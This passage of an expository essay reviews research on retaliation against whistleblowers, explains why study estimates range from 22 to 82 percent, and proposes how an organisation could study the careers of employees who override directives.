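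Earlier surveys of government employees found lower rates. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. In a survey of 7,663 Australian public servants by A. J. Brown and colleagues for *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), 22 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing in the public interest said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. More recent US federal figures are hard to obtain, partly because the Office of Personnel Management cancelled its 2025 survey of federal employees, which normally asks whether they can report a violation without fear of reprisal.

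Studies of well-known whistleblowers report much more retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) reported that about two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, and that many believed employers in their field had blacklisted them.

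The gap between 22 and 82 percent largely reflects whom the researchers could find. The Australian survey went only to current government employees, so it missed anyone whose agency had driven them out, and its estimate is too low. The fraud study included only major scandals with a publicly named employee. It left out problems that were fixed quickly after an employee told a manager, so its figure is far too high for reports in general. Employees may also be more likely to remember a missed promotion as retaliation, rather than as deserved, if their warning proved right.

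None of these studies isolates people who overrode a directive. They could fare better than whistleblowers, because overriding within one's authority doesn't require accusing anyone and may go unnoticed. They could also fare worse, because an overseer who rejects a lawful recommendation usually can't invoke a statute for protection, as whistleblowers often can. A hospital or benefits agency could find out by following its staff for several years and comparing the pay, evaluations and departures of people who override at different rates in similar cases. It would have to keep individual figures from their managers, or the study could itself discourage overrides.
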